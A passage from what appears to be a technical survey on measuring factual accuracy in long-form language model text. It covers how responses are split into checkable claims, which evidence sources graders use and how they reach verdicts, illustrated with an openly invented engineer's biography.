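Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested these explanations by giving GPT-4o the same 183 names. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% when they asked for 100 words to 90.5% when they asked for 500. To see whether early errors lead to more errors later, they altered facts in the opening sentence, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had the model continue from there. In the rest of the text, 91.2% of claims were supported, compared with 90.8% after an unaltered opening. This gives no sign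 that early errors lead to more later ones, though the test was mild because 83% of the claims in the altered openings were still supported.

The amount of preceding text made almost no difference either. When GPT-4o wrote a 200-word section on someone's career, the score stayed near 92.5% whether the section before it was short or long. The amount written on one topic mattered more. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words on early life and, in a separate reply, 400 words on career, 86.0% of the claims were supported, compared with 88.3% when it divided each 400-word reply equally between the two topics. The most likely explanation is that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then fills the remaining space with less certain ones. However, nobody observed the model's knowledge directly, and the experiments covered only GPT-4o.

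### Scores since 2023

Models released in 2025 score much better on these prompts. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used its o3 model to list the claims in each biography and check them with a web browser. The card's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives the error rates for models writing from memory: 3.7% of claims for gpt-5-thinking, 5.6% for GPT-4o, 24.2% for o3 and 37.7% for o4-mini. With browsing, the rate was 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking and 5.7% for o3, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. VentureBeat reported that Grok 4.1 had a rate of 2.97% in xAI's test of 500 biography questions, down from 9.89% for earlier versions.

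Subtracting these rates from 100 doesn't make them comparable with the 2023 scores. The earlier annotators counted a claim as unsupported if Wikipedia didn't support it, whereas o3, as the grader, could search the whole web and had a separate label for claims it was unsure about. Changing the grader can change scores a lot. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) compared three automatic graders on biographies by the same ten models. The graders gave the models different scores (GPT-4 got 73.1, 59.9 or 50.1) but ranked them similarly, and the new grader's scores had a correlation above 0.99 with those of each older one. Comparisons within one test are safer. In OpenAI's test without browsing, gpt-5-thinking's error rate was less than a sixth of o3's.

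### Two people with the same name

Checking claims one at a time can miss a false biography in which every claim is true of somebody. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) reports a test in which the open model Llama-2-13b-chat was asked for a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has pages for a swimmer and an American football coach of that name. The model mixed the two men in a paragraph that seems to describe one person, who was born in 1936 and died in 1970.

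A standard grader checks each claim separately. It finds the birth year on the swimmer's page and the death on the coach's page, and marks these and every other claim in the paragraph as supported. The paragraph scores 100%, yet a reader would wrongly believe that a swimmer had died in his thirties in 1970.

To fix this, Chiang and Lee sort the claims into groups before checking them. Claims belong together if a reader with no outside knowledge would think they describe the same individual. The grader then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the whole group against that page alone. The claims in this example form a single group. If the grader picks the swimmer's page, the date of death fails, and if it picks the coach's page, the birth year fails.

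One study tested three models on names that several people share, giving each model five Wikipedia passages to work from. Human annotators scored 100 paragraphs from each model, with and without grouping the claims. Grouping lowered Llama's score from 94.8% to 78.4% and that of Tulu, another open model, from 91.9% to 83.2%. Tulu overtook Llama because it was better at keeping the people apart, although Llama was better at copying sentences from the passages. ChatGPT's score fell only from 98.3% to 92.1%, because it usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

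Chiang and Lee picked the names for their ambiguity, so these figures show how bad the problem can get rather than how common it is. *WildHallucinations* removed ambiguous names, which made its evidence cleaner but left it unable to detect this kind of mistake.

### Claims with nothing to look up

Causal and evaluative claims are hard to check even when they mention entities. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker can look up the victory and the reputation, but confirming both would not show that the victory solidified the reputation. Chiang and Lee make the same point with the claim that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Both facts are true, but one does not cause the other.

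Splitting such a sentence into smaller claims therefore removes the part most in need of checking, but leaving it whole makes it hard to search for. Song and colleagues looked at 40 claims from GPT-4o's lay explanations and book continuations that their tool had marked as unsupported, and found no direct evidence against them. One claim says that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. None of the search results mentioned both stuffed tigers and the era, and further searching didn't show whether the claim was true. Other claims, such as one that Germany was maintaining its competitive edge, were so broad that checking them would require evidence from many documents.

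Biographies contain claims like these too, as the sentence about Norris shows, but fewer relative to claims about dates, places and jobs, so an evaluator can ignore the problem for longer.

### Beyond biographies and Wikipedia

A model that outperforms another on biographies may not do so on other kinds of text. Song and colleagues scored 16 models on six kinds of text, using a measure that rewards both accuracy and the number of supported claims. Claude 3 Haiku scored 37.1 on biographies, nearly twice the 19.4 of OLMo-7B, a small open model. On lay explanations they scored almost the same, 58.7 and 58.8. With only 50 prompts of each kind, small differences mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap on one task and none on another.

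Text that is easy to check can still be hard for a model to get right. In the same study, GPT-4o scored 56.7 on biographies and 86.7 on LongFact prompts. In OpenAI's test without browsing, 24.2% of o3's claims in biographies contained errors, compared with 5.9% of its claims in replies about LongFact's broad concepts. This may be partly because the biography prompts include obscure people, while a question about a broad concept lets the model choose what to mention.

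Relying on Wikipedia leaves out much of what people ask about. *WildHallucinations* took its entities from one million real conversations with chatbots, and 52% of them had no Wikipedia page among the evidence. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers dropped any entity for which they found no usable web page. All eight models compared, including two that could search the web, were less likely to produce a description free of unsupported claims when the entity had no Wikipedia page.

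For people with little written about them, the best source may be the person described. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on the author's own biography and used personal knowledge to find the errors. Such knowledge can settle claims that no web page mentions, but a test on one person is weak evidence of how well models do on others.

### Choosing test prompts

The mix of prompts can change a score as much as the choice of model. Suppose a test covered only the two ends of the 2023 scale, where ChatGPT scored 80% on the most famous people and 16% on the most obscure. Its average would be 48% with equal numbers of each, but about 74% with nine famous people for every obscure one. An evaluator should therefore include several levels of rarity and publish a score for each, so that readers can work out the average for a different mix.

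The same applies to fields. In *WildHallucinations*, seven of the 15 models had more than 90% of their claims supported on computing topics, but only two did on people. Mistral-7B, one of the smaller models, scored 86.0% on computing and 58.9% on people. There is less evidence about regions. Min and colleagues included many nationalities, and models seem likely to score about the same on someone famous in a country with little English-language coverage as on an obscure person. *WildHallucinations* covers only English conversations, so it provides little evidence on this.

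Some of the names should belong to more than one person, and the grader should distinguish between those people. Every model should get the same instruction about length, because a longer biography is likely to contain a larger share of errors. Because models rank so differently on other tasks, the test should also include lay explanations or answers to history questions. People should read a sample of the causal claims that a search can't settle.

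The right mix also depends on the purpose. Obeso and colleagues wanted many errors to train their detectors on, so they combined questions on specific topics, biographies of famous people, requests for citations and questions about landmark court cases. They also prompted the models to give as many names, numbers and dates as possible. This probably pushes a model past the facts it gets right most reliably, so the error rate may well be higher than ordinary users would see. An evaluator who wants to estimate the rate users see should take subjects from real conversations, as *WildHallucinations* did, and ask about them the way users do.

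## Splitting a text into claims that can be checked

To check a model's response, the evaluator first splits it into a list of statements to look up. The grader judges only what is on that list. If the splitting drops a condition, a true statement can become a false one, and the error is counted against the model that wrote the text.

### An invented biography

Ottilie Brandvik is an invented bridge engineer, and her firm, her bridge and her medal are invented too. Suppose someone asks a model to write her biography and it replies:

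> Ottilie Brandvik was a Norwegian bridge engineer, born in Bergen in 1921. She graduated from the technical university in Trondheim in 1946 and joined the firm Lunde & Falk the same year. Her first major design, the Skarn Bridge, opened in 1958 with a main span of 310 metres, the longest the firm had built until then. The bridge is a harp for the wind, and no crossing in Norway is lovelier. A storm damaged its deck in 1961, and she left the firm in 1964 because it refused to publish her wind-tunnel results. She won the Aasgard Medal in 1971 and died in Oslo in 1998.

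An evaluator can draw 12 verifiable claims from this text:

1. Ottilie Brandvik was a Norwegian bridge engineer.
2. Ottilie Brandvik was born in Bergen in 1921.
3. Ottilie Brandvik graduated from the technical university in Trondheim in 1946.
4. Ottilie Brandvik joined the firm Lunde & Falk in 1946.
5. The Skarn Bridge was Ottilie Brandvik's first major design.
6. The Skarn Bridge opened in 1958.
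7. The Skarn Bridge has a main span of 310 metres.
8. The main span of the Skarn Bridge was the longest that Lunde & Falk had built up to 1958.
9. A storm damaged the deck of the Skarn Bridge in 1961.
10. Ottilie Brandvik left Lunde & Falk in 1964 because the firm refused to publish her wind-tunnel results.
11. Ottilie Brandvik won the Aasgard Medal in 1971.
12. Ottilie Brandvik died in Oslo in 1998.

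The fourth sentence adds no claims to the list. "The bridge is a harp for the wind" is a metaphor and "no crossing in Norway is lovelier" is an opinion, so no evidence could confirm or refute either. Claim 5 is harder to classify because people might disagree about what makes a design "major". A stricter evaluator would drop it, but a list of Brandvik's bridges would probably be enough to check it.

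### How large a claim should be

The first sentence of the biography could count as one unit, two verifiable claims (1 and 2 on the list), or four atomic facts: that Brandvik was Norwegian, was a bridge engineer, was born in Bergen, and was born in 1921. If only the year is wrong, the whole sentence counts as wrong under the first method, one claim out of two under the second, and one fact out of four under the third.

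Scoring claims rather than sentences can change the result a lot. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had a grader check biographies against Wikipedia both claim by claim and sentence by sentence. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences. The claim figure leaves out subjective claims, so the two figures don't cover quite the same material. But most of the gap is presumably there because a sentence held about five claims, and one wrong claim was enough to make the whole sentence incorrect.

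Smaller units are also easier to judge. The same team had GPT-4o regrade samples of 400 units. GPT-4o agreed with the original grader on 89% to 92% of claims, depending on which model had written them, and on 81.5% to 85% of sentences.

Splitting text into smaller claims doesn't suit every method, though. One technique that Bouchard and colleagues tested turns each claim into a question and checks whether a model answers it consistently. It did badly on claims such as "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The natural question is what her profession was, but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model can give different answers that are all correct. The original sentence listed all five professions, and a question about the full list has a single correct answer.

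Song and colleagues wanted claims that were between an atomic fact and a sentence in size. Their tool, *VERISCORE*, extracts claims that describe "a single event or state with all necessary modifiers". An event is a change, such as Jensen Huang founding NVIDIA in California in 1993. A state is a condition, such as Westborough being a town in Massachusetts. The place and year stay attached to the founding because they help identify it, and the grader has to find support for the founding, the place and the year. Claim 2 keeps Brandvik's birthplace and birth year together for the same reason.

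### Making a claim stand alone

A grader usually searches for each claim separately, so each claim has to make sense without its surrounding text. Nobody could check "She left the firm in 1964" without knowing who she was and which firm it was. Min and colleagues' 2023 tool extracted claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of Lanny Flaherty. The pronoun caused little trouble in their study because the grader already had the relevant Wikipedia article, but a web search for that sentence would not show which actor it was about.

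*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a program that repairs such claims. In its example, a model splits a sentence about Albert Einstein's work on relativity and his Nobel Prize, and the second claim is "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921". Checking that every name in the sentence appears somewhere in the list of claims misses the problem, because Einstein's name is in the first claim. Checking each claim separately catches the pronoun, which the program then replaces with his name.

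*VERISCORE* tries to avoid this repair by showing the model the neighbouring sentences during extraction. Each window contains one target sentence between two markers, with up to three sentences before it and one after it. The model extracts claims only from the target, and the window then moves to the next sentence. If the text replies to a question or request, the program puts that question or request at the front of every window.

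The fifth sentence of Brandvik's biography needs all of this context. In "its deck", "its" refers to the Skarn Bridge, named two sentences earlier. "The firm" is Lunde & Falk, named three sentences earlier, in the first sentence of the window. Brandvik's name appears only in the opening sentence, which is outside the window, so the model has to get it from the user's request.

When the text doesn't contain the missing detail, the extractor should leave the gap. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, includes this rule in its extractor's instructions. If a summary says "The council expects the vote to happen next month" without making clear which month that is, the extractor must not supply one. It must keep vague text equally vague or omit it. It must also keep attributions. If a summary says that John Smith said a law would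 take effect in July 2026, the claim is that he said so. Without the attribution, the grader would check the law's date, which could be wrong even if the summary reports his words accurately.

### The comparison with SAFE

Song and colleagues compared their extractor with the one in SAFE, an earlier tool that also checks claims against Google results. They say SAFE splits text using Min and colleagues' prompt almost unchanged, then has a model rewrite each claim to clear up vague references and decide whether it is relevant enough to check.

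Three annotators each read the same 120 texts, 15 from each of eight collections. For each text, they saw the claim lists from SAFE and *VERISCORE* in random order and chose the one with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. They preferred *VERISCORE*'s list in about 93% of the 360 judgments. They chose SAFE's in only 26, and hesitated over 19 of those. They also clearly preferred *VERISCORE*'s lists for biographies, the kind of text SAFE's prompt was written for.

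The test's design partly explains the size of *VERISCORE*'s win. The annotators were looking for exactly what *VERISCORE* aims to produce, and the collections included short stories and personal anecdotes, where a tool that extracts everything is bound to score poorly. The comparison also left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, though including it might not have helped SAFE much. In a separate trial on five texts, the check removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant.

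### Common faults in claim lists

The annotators' main complaints about SAFE illustrate bad splitting. SAFE split one description of Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. The last claim implies the other three, so if it is true, the text gets credit for four true claims when it made only one statement.

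Other claims were too trivial or too vague to be worth checking. "3.2 is a number" can't be wrong, and "All My Sons has key themes" would be true of almost any play. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* reports the same fault in lists made with Min and colleagues' method, which contained claims such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". When three annotators rated the lists for 25 replies, that method scored near zero for avoiding repetition, although it covered the text as fully as any of the other methods.

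Extraction can also drop a condition that a claim depends on. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *VERIFACT* that SAFE had extracted the claim "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more" from an answer that predicted this fall only if people stopped wanting gold for jewellery. A search based on the shortened claim would test a much stronger forecast than the model made.

Claim 8 in the Brandvik list is vulnerable in the same way. If the extractor drops "up to 1958", the claim becomes that the Skarn Bridge had the longest span the firm ever built. That would be false if the firm built a longer span in the 1970s, even though the sentence in the biography would still be true.

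The opposite fault is adding too much. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) read some of the claims extracted with *VERISCORE*'s method and found that it sometimes adds context that isn't in the source text. Suppose an extractor turns claim 6 into "The Skarn Bridge near Bergen opened in 1958", though the biography doesn't give the bridge's location. If the bridge is somewhere else, the grader will find an error that isn't in the biography.

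### Errors in the connection between facts

Claim 10 is about why Brandvik left her firm. Suppose she did leave in 1964 and the firm had refused to publish her results, but she left to take a better job in Oslo. An extractor that splits the claim in two will produce "Brandvik left Lunde & Falk in 1964" and "Lunde & Falk refused to publish Brandvik's wind-tunnel results". Both are true, and neither contains the false "because", so the finer split removes the error. The sentence about Chuck Norris's victory and his reputation has the same weakness.

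This makes purely grammatical splitting rules risky. Tran and colleagues count a claim as atomic only if it passes a test of sentence structure. A claim fails if "and" or a similar word joins two parts that each have their own subject and verb, or if it contains an adverbial clause, such as one beginning with "because". On 200 claims that people checked, the test raised false alarms 4% of the time, compared with 19% for a simple search for words like "and" and "because". But claim 10 contains an adverbial clause, and the program's standard repair, which cuts a failing claim at that clause, would produce the pair of harmless claims that hides the error.

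Some sentences have no smaller claims worth extracting. Song and colleagues cite the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for clear cases of serious misconduct. Nearly all of its content is the link between the impeachment and the precedent. They also admit that their definition of a verifiable claim is provisional. They can't say whether the Norris sentence describes one state or an event and two states, and the same doubt applies to claim 10.

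### Keeping conditions and causes

*VERIFACT* measures how much information is lost when a tool splits answers into claims. Four annotators each examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from two models' answers to real users' prompts, and judged 12.7% of the claims incomplete. Of those, 51% had lost a condition, 38% contained an ambiguous term, and 6% were comparisons with one side missing. Clarifying names and pronouns would therefore have fixed fewer than half of the incomplete claims. SAFE also missed an average of 1.24 facts per answer entirely, compared with about 25 it extracted. The missing facts were typically relations of time or cause between sentences.

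*VERIFACT* adds a repair stage to SAFE's splitting. Three language models look for incomplete claims, and a claim counts as incomplete if any one of them flags it. A program also marks words in the reply that appear in none of the claims, and the models decide whether those words express a missing relation. A model then rewrites the incomplete claims and writes new ones for the missing relations. Individually, the three models agreed poorly with the annotators, but together they found 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing facts. The team accepts the resulting false alarms, arguing that a complete claim usually stays complete when rewritten. The gains were useful but left most of the faults in place. *VERIFACT* produced 19.2% fewer incomplete claims than the best competing method, and its repair stage cut missing facts by 37%.

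*TriQua* instead writes the core of each claim as a triple (subject, relation, object) and attaches conditions as labelled qualifiers. For example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments" becomes the triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) with two qualifiers, one for the year and one for the exclusion. The grader receives the triple and its qualifiers together, so no context is lost, and marks which of them are wrong. The score counts each triple and each qualifier separately.

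In this form, claim 10 would be (Ottilie Brandvik, left, Lunde & Falk), with one qualifier for the year and another for the cause. If she left for a better job, a checker would reject the cause and keep the rest. That seems fairer than rejecting the whole claim, and much better than missing the error.

*TriQua*'s measured advantage is small. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, its scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for RefChecker, which uses triples without qualifiers, and 9.0 for *VERISCORE*. Biographies may not show the method at its best, because many of their facts fit into plain triples. On replies to LongFact prompts, which cover more abstract subjects, a model acting as judge rated 98.5% of *TriQua*'s claims as following from the source text, compared with 97.0% for *VERISCORE* and 92.9% for RefChecker. *VERISCORE* did better at making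 claims stand alone (98.0% against 95.4% for *TriQua*), perhaps because it adds context freely.

### How finely to split

The right amount of splitting depends partly on the grader. A small model trained on short statements may misjudge claim 10, while a stronger one might judge a whole sentence correctly. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* therefore trains the splitter to suit the grader that will check its claims.

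The splitter, a model with 8 billion parameters, processes each sentence in four steps. It picks out the part that evidence could confirm or refute, rewrites that part so that it makes sense on its own, lists relations such as cause, time and attribution, and then splits the sentence while keeping those relations. The first stage of training used about 13,700 examples written by a much larger model. The second stage rewarded correct formatting, claims that led the grader to the right verdict on the sentence, and claims that passed a quality checklist.

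The team compared splitters on six test sets using macro-F1, which averages one score for the "supported" verdict and one for the "unsupported" verdict. Each score balances false alarms against missed cases.

| Splitter | Claims per input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues' prompt | 22.9 | 65.5% |
| *VERISCORE*'s prompt | 8.3 | 69.8% |
| The trained splitter | 8.1 | 71.8% |
| DyDecomp, trained to decide when to split | 1.7 | 65.9% |

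Methods that split text very little or very finely did worse than those in between. DyDecomp hardly split at all, and on one set of long replies it recognised only 8% of the unsupported ones, probably because a search for a large block of text seldom turns up evidence against one detail in it. The trained splitter did only modestly better than *VERISCORE*, and a model with 405 billion parameters came within a point of the trained splitter using the same four-step prompt and no special training.

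Training a splitter to maximize its grader's score is also risky. When the team rewarded only formatting and correct verdicts, the splitter made fewer, coarser claims. Its score rose on text similar to its training data but fell from 68.6% to 64.9% on a set of general-knowledge answers. The quality checklist and the initial examples prevented most of that loss.

Wang and colleagues split a sentence only if it looks complicated. Their tool, *ElementCheck*, finds pairs of entities that the sentence connects and draws them as a network. If the network is in one piece and no two entities are more than three links apart, the grader judges the whole sentence. Otherwise it judges each pair, with the full sentence as context. If some pairs remain unsettled, the tool rewrites them as claims with the relevant context and searches again. The grader would probably judge the fifth sentence of Brandvik's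 biography pair by pair, because the sentence states no link between her departure and the storm or the deck.

Using GPT-4o-mini, the method judged about 18 sentences per reply, compared with 34 claims for *VERISCORE* and 94 for SAFE. On 2,468 sentences that both the method and *VERISCORE* covered, it averaged 57% accuracy across the three verdicts, compared with 52% for *VERISCORE*. With only two verdicts, supported and unsupported, both were about 74% accurate.

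Rewriting and searching again may matter more than using the network to choose which sentences get that treatment. When Wang and colleagues sent the same share of sentences down the longer route but chose them at random, by length or by number of entities, accuracy on two verdicts was 65.1% to 65.7%, compared with 66.1% when they used the network. In another test, which didn't use the network to choose sentences, rewriting and searching again raised the share of unsupported sentences that the tool caught from 16% to 52%.

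It may be best not to split a short statement when the evidence is already available. *TriQua* includes a test in which a strong model that judged each statement whole scored 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for *TriQua* and 83.6% for *VERISCORE*. With a smaller model, judging statements whole beat *TriQua* by four points. Splitting gives a grader more chances to make a mistake, and wrongly rejecting one piece means rejecting the whole statement. We can't infer much from this test about long biographies, for which someone still has to find the evidence and locate the errors.

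### Whether splitting is still the weak step

On straightforward factual text, a good model now makes few splitting errors. Two members of Bouchard's team read 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 replies about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. All but one (99.8%) were faithful to the reply, and 13 (3.2%) could not be understood on their own. The model missed only three claims. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), 96% of 500 claims extracted from AI-written memos about 30 companies began and ended in the right place, and all 500 kept their intended meaning.

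These results are better than those in *VERIFACT*, which found that 12.7% of claims were incomplete, but the studies used different extractors and different kinds of text. The 410-claim audit also didn't count trivial or repeated claims, so a list could score well and still contain four versions of the fact about Longwood House.

Claim extractors still perform poorly on harder text. *Peerify* (2026) tested three of them on academic peer reviews, which are full of phrases such as "the method" and "Figure 1". A judge model scored them between 0.31 and 0.45 out of 1 for keeping to one assertion per claim, and between 0.33 and 0.52 for making claims stand alone. At least one extractor was a small model, and a strict judge may have lowered the scores further, but the scores are too far below 1 to dismiss.

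For biographies, grading the claims now seems to be a larger problem than splitting the text. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators reviewed *VERISCORE*'s verdicts on 300 claims, two-thirds of them from biographies. Where the annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. Bad splitting may have caused some of the wrong "unsupported" verdicts. But human audits have found few faults in the claims, so most of these errors more likely occurred because the grader missed or misread the evidence.

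## Finding evidence and judging each claim

A grader can compare a claim only with the evidence it finds. If it finds nothing relevant, it can't distinguish a true claim from an invented one and gives both the same verdict. Missing evidence is the hardest problem in judging claims, and how often it arises depends on where the grader looks.

### Support from a named source

Min and colleagues asked their annotators whether Wikipedia supported each claim, not whether the claim was true. They argued that truthfulness should depend on a particular source that readers trust, because sources sometimes conflict. Wikipedia suited biographies, and they suggested news articles for recent events and scientific papers for scientific findings.

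This gives annotators a question they can answer, but it also changes what the score means. A biography that includes a correct detail from a local newspaper loses credit if Wikipedia omits it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* compared several versions of a small model, each trained with a different method for reducing errors. It checked their biographies first against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the versions that wrote long replies, and the ranking of the versions changed. Passages from the Wikipedia articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Changing the evidence source affected the scores more than changing the training method did, so a score means little unless it is reported with its source.

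### Four kinds of evidence source

| Source | Coverage | Cost | Repeatability | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One encyclopedia | Only subjects with an article, and only what the article includes | Low | High with a dated copy | As recent as the copy |
| Search snippets | Broad, but a sentence or two per page | At least one search for most claims | Low | High |
| Full web pages | Broad and detailed, except for paywalled pages | Searches plus downloading and more reading | Low | High |
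| Frozen page collection | Whatever the collector saved | High at first, then close to nothing | High | Declines with age |

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, measured how often Wikipedia covers the subjects a model writes about. They had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, choosing new subjects by following links in its own articles. In a random sample of 1,000 articles, 567 subjects had a Wikipedia page. A search of 133 vetted websites, including other encyclopedias, government sites and academic publishers, found usable evidence for 779.

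Search engines cover more subjects but return very little text about each. Song and colleagues gave their grader the title, link and snippet of up to ten Google results per claim. In a similar setting, *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that snippets averaged 24 words, while the full pages averaged 7,054 words.

Reading full pages instead of just snippets may settle fewer claims than one would expect. Song and colleagues opened the pages for 15 claims that snippets had left inconclusive. Two of the claims were too vague to check, and the full pages settled only one of the rest, which described Angular, a web-programming tool, as Google's. A notice at the bottom of the page confirmed it. Further searches on the other 12 found weak evidence against one, a claim about batteries. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the evidence is often missing from the easily searchable web,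 not just from the snippets.

Live search results are also hard to reproduce. Fang and Mackenzie (2026), in *FactSearch*, point out that commercial search results can change with the date, the user's location and the version of the search service. If a score changes between two runs, an evaluator can't easily tell whether the grader reasoned differently or received different pages.

One solution is to save the search results. *SciHazard* (2026), a test of safety risks in scientific text, excludes anything published after April 15, 2026 from its searches and publishes every search response. Anyone who repeats the evaluation gets the same evidence without paying for searches. *FVA-RAG* (2025) also uses saved search results but doesn't publish them because the text belongs to other people. It publishes only file sizes and digital fingerprints, which outsiders can use to confirm that a copy is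 identical but not to obtain one.

Saved search results help less when the claims are used as queries, because a new model will make new claims. *SciHazard* runs a live search for any query that isn't in its collection. Saeed and Razniewski avoid this by searching only for the subject's name. They can then use the same pages to check every model that writes about that subject, and a false detail in an article can't influence which pages the search returns.

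### From claim to verdict

To judge a claim, the grader writes a query, retrieves evidence, compares each part of the claim with it, and gives a verdict. Song and colleagues' tool uses the claim itself as the query, so it would search for "The Skarn Bridge opened in 1958" as written. Fang and Mackenzie's tool writes two queries per claim, to reduce the risk that a single wording retrieves mostly supporting evidence.

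Comparing each part matters because most claims have several. "Ottilie Brandvik was born in Bergen in 1921" includes a place and a year, and a source may confirm one and not the other. Song and colleagues use these rules:

- A claim is *supported* if the evidence supports every part and contradicts none.
- A claim is *contradicted* if the evidence contradicts at least one part and nothing supports that part.
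- A claim is *inconclusive* if the evidence neither supports nor contradicts some part, or if it both supports and contradicts the same part.

The definitions of "contradicted" and "inconclusive" overlap. If a source gives a different birth year and no birthplace, the claim about Brandvik's birth meets both. The grader instructions in *ElementCheck* leave the same overlap unresolved. It makes sense to label such a claim contradicted, because a claim with one false part is false whatever the evidence about the rest.

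Some graders are much more lenient. *DR3-Eval* (2026), which tests AI-written research reports, tells its grader to accept a statement if the source has content relevant to any part of it and nothing is obviously wrong. If a source gave Bergen as Brandvik's birthplace but no year, her birth claim would pass under that rule but be inconclusive under Song and colleagues' rule. Two teams can therefore report different scores for the same text and evidence.

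### Verdicts on the Brandvik biography

Suppose a grader finds the following evidence for the 12 claims in the biography. The evidence is invented, like Brandvik herself.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Norwegian bridge engineer | An obituary agrees | Supported |
| 2. Born in Bergen in 1921 | The birth register gives Bergen, 1919 | Contradicted |
| 3. Graduated in Trondheim in 1946 | The university's list of graduates agrees | Supported |
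| 4. Joined Lunde & Falk in 1946 | The obituary agrees | Supported |
| 5. Skarn Bridge was her first major design | The obituary agrees | Supported |
| 6. Bridge opened in 1958 | A newspaper report on the opening agrees | Supported |
| 7. Main span of 310 metres | The newspaper and an engineering journal agree | Supported |
| 8. Longest span the firm had built up to 1958 | The newspaper agrees, but the journal lists a 325-metre span that the firm finished in 1955 | Inconclusive |
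| 9. Storm damaged the deck in 1961 | No source mentions a storm | Inconclusive |
| 10. Left the firm in 1964 because it refused to publish her results | The obituary gives the year but no reason | Inconclusive |
| 11. Won the Aasgard Medal in 1971 | The complete list of winners doesn't include her | Contradicted |
| 12. Died in Oslo in 1998 | The obituary agrees | Supported |

This gives seven supported claims, two contradicted claims and three inconclusive ones. The grader rejects claim 2 even though the birthplace is right. It can't accept claim 10 because the evidence covers her departure but not the reason for it. No source confirms claim 9 or claim 11, but only claim 11 counts as contradicted.

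### When a missing mention is evidence

When a source doesn't mention a fact, the omission counts against the claim if the source would almost certainly have included the fact were it true. For example, a name missing from a complete list of medal winners counts against the claim that the person won a medal, but a short article about a bridge that doesn't mention a storm doesn't count against the claim that the storm happened, since the writer could easily have left it out.

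The more complete a source is, the more a claim's absence from it counts against the claim. Suppose a source includes a true claim of a given kind with probability c and never includes a false one. Failing to find the claim there multiplies the odds that it is true by 1 − c. If the list of winners is 99% complete and Brandvik isn't on it, even odds that Brandvik won the medal fall to 1 to 100, or about a 1% chance. If articles about storm-damaged bridges mention the damage 20% of the time, finding no mention lowers even odds on the storm claim only to 0.8 to 1, or a 44% chance.

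Missing mentions accounted for a good part of the errors that Min and colleagues examined. Here is the full breakdown of their 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI:

| Why the claim was marked unsupported | Claims |
|---|---|
| One sentence in Wikipedia contradicts a name, number, date or other word | 10 |
| One sentence contradicts the claim in a less direct way | 3 |
| Contradiction found only by reading the whole page, often because a fact is missing | 7 |
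| The claim is subjective | 5 |
| The annotator made a mistake | 3 |
| The claim is irrelevant to the person | 1 |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | 1 |

A specific sentence contradicted only 13 of the 30. In both published examples of whole-page contradictions, the page doesn't mention what was claimed. If Julia Faye's page has a full filmography, the absence of *Cleopatra* is good evidence against the claim about her and that film. The actor Kang Ji-hwan's page doesn't mention any donations to charities, but few pages would list them all, so the claim that he has donated money looks inconclusive rather than contradicted.

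One annotator wrongly rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul* because Arbore's page didn't mention it, although the newspaper's own page did. Min and colleagues say that most of the annotators' mistakes happened this way, with a true but minor fact missing from the person's page.

Graders that see only snippets are poorly equipped to make this judgment. A 24-word extract from a filmography can't show that the full list is complete or that a film is missing from it.

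### Claims that the evidence does not settle

Using the rules above, Song and colleagues' three annotators reached these verdicts on their sample of 320 claims:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive: no evidence on some part | 128 | 40% |
| Inconclusive: evidence on both sides | 7 | 2.2% |

Song and colleagues merged contradicted claims with inconclusive ones into a single "unsupported" category because the evidence contradicted so few claims. Many other graders do the same. Merging also means the grader doesn't have to tell the two apart, which current systems do badly. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. It also cites research in which large models tended to answer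 when the evidence was insufficient, while small ones sometimes abstained or made mistakes even when it was sufficient.

But merging changes the meaning of "error". As *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) points out, weak evidence can leave a claim unsettled whether the claim is true or false. In the sample of 320, the share of false claims could be anywhere from 2.8%, if every inconclusive claim is true, to 45%, if every one is false. An "unsupported" rate of 45% is the upper end of that range. The rate also depends on the search engine as well as the model, and it can fall when someone publishes a new web page.

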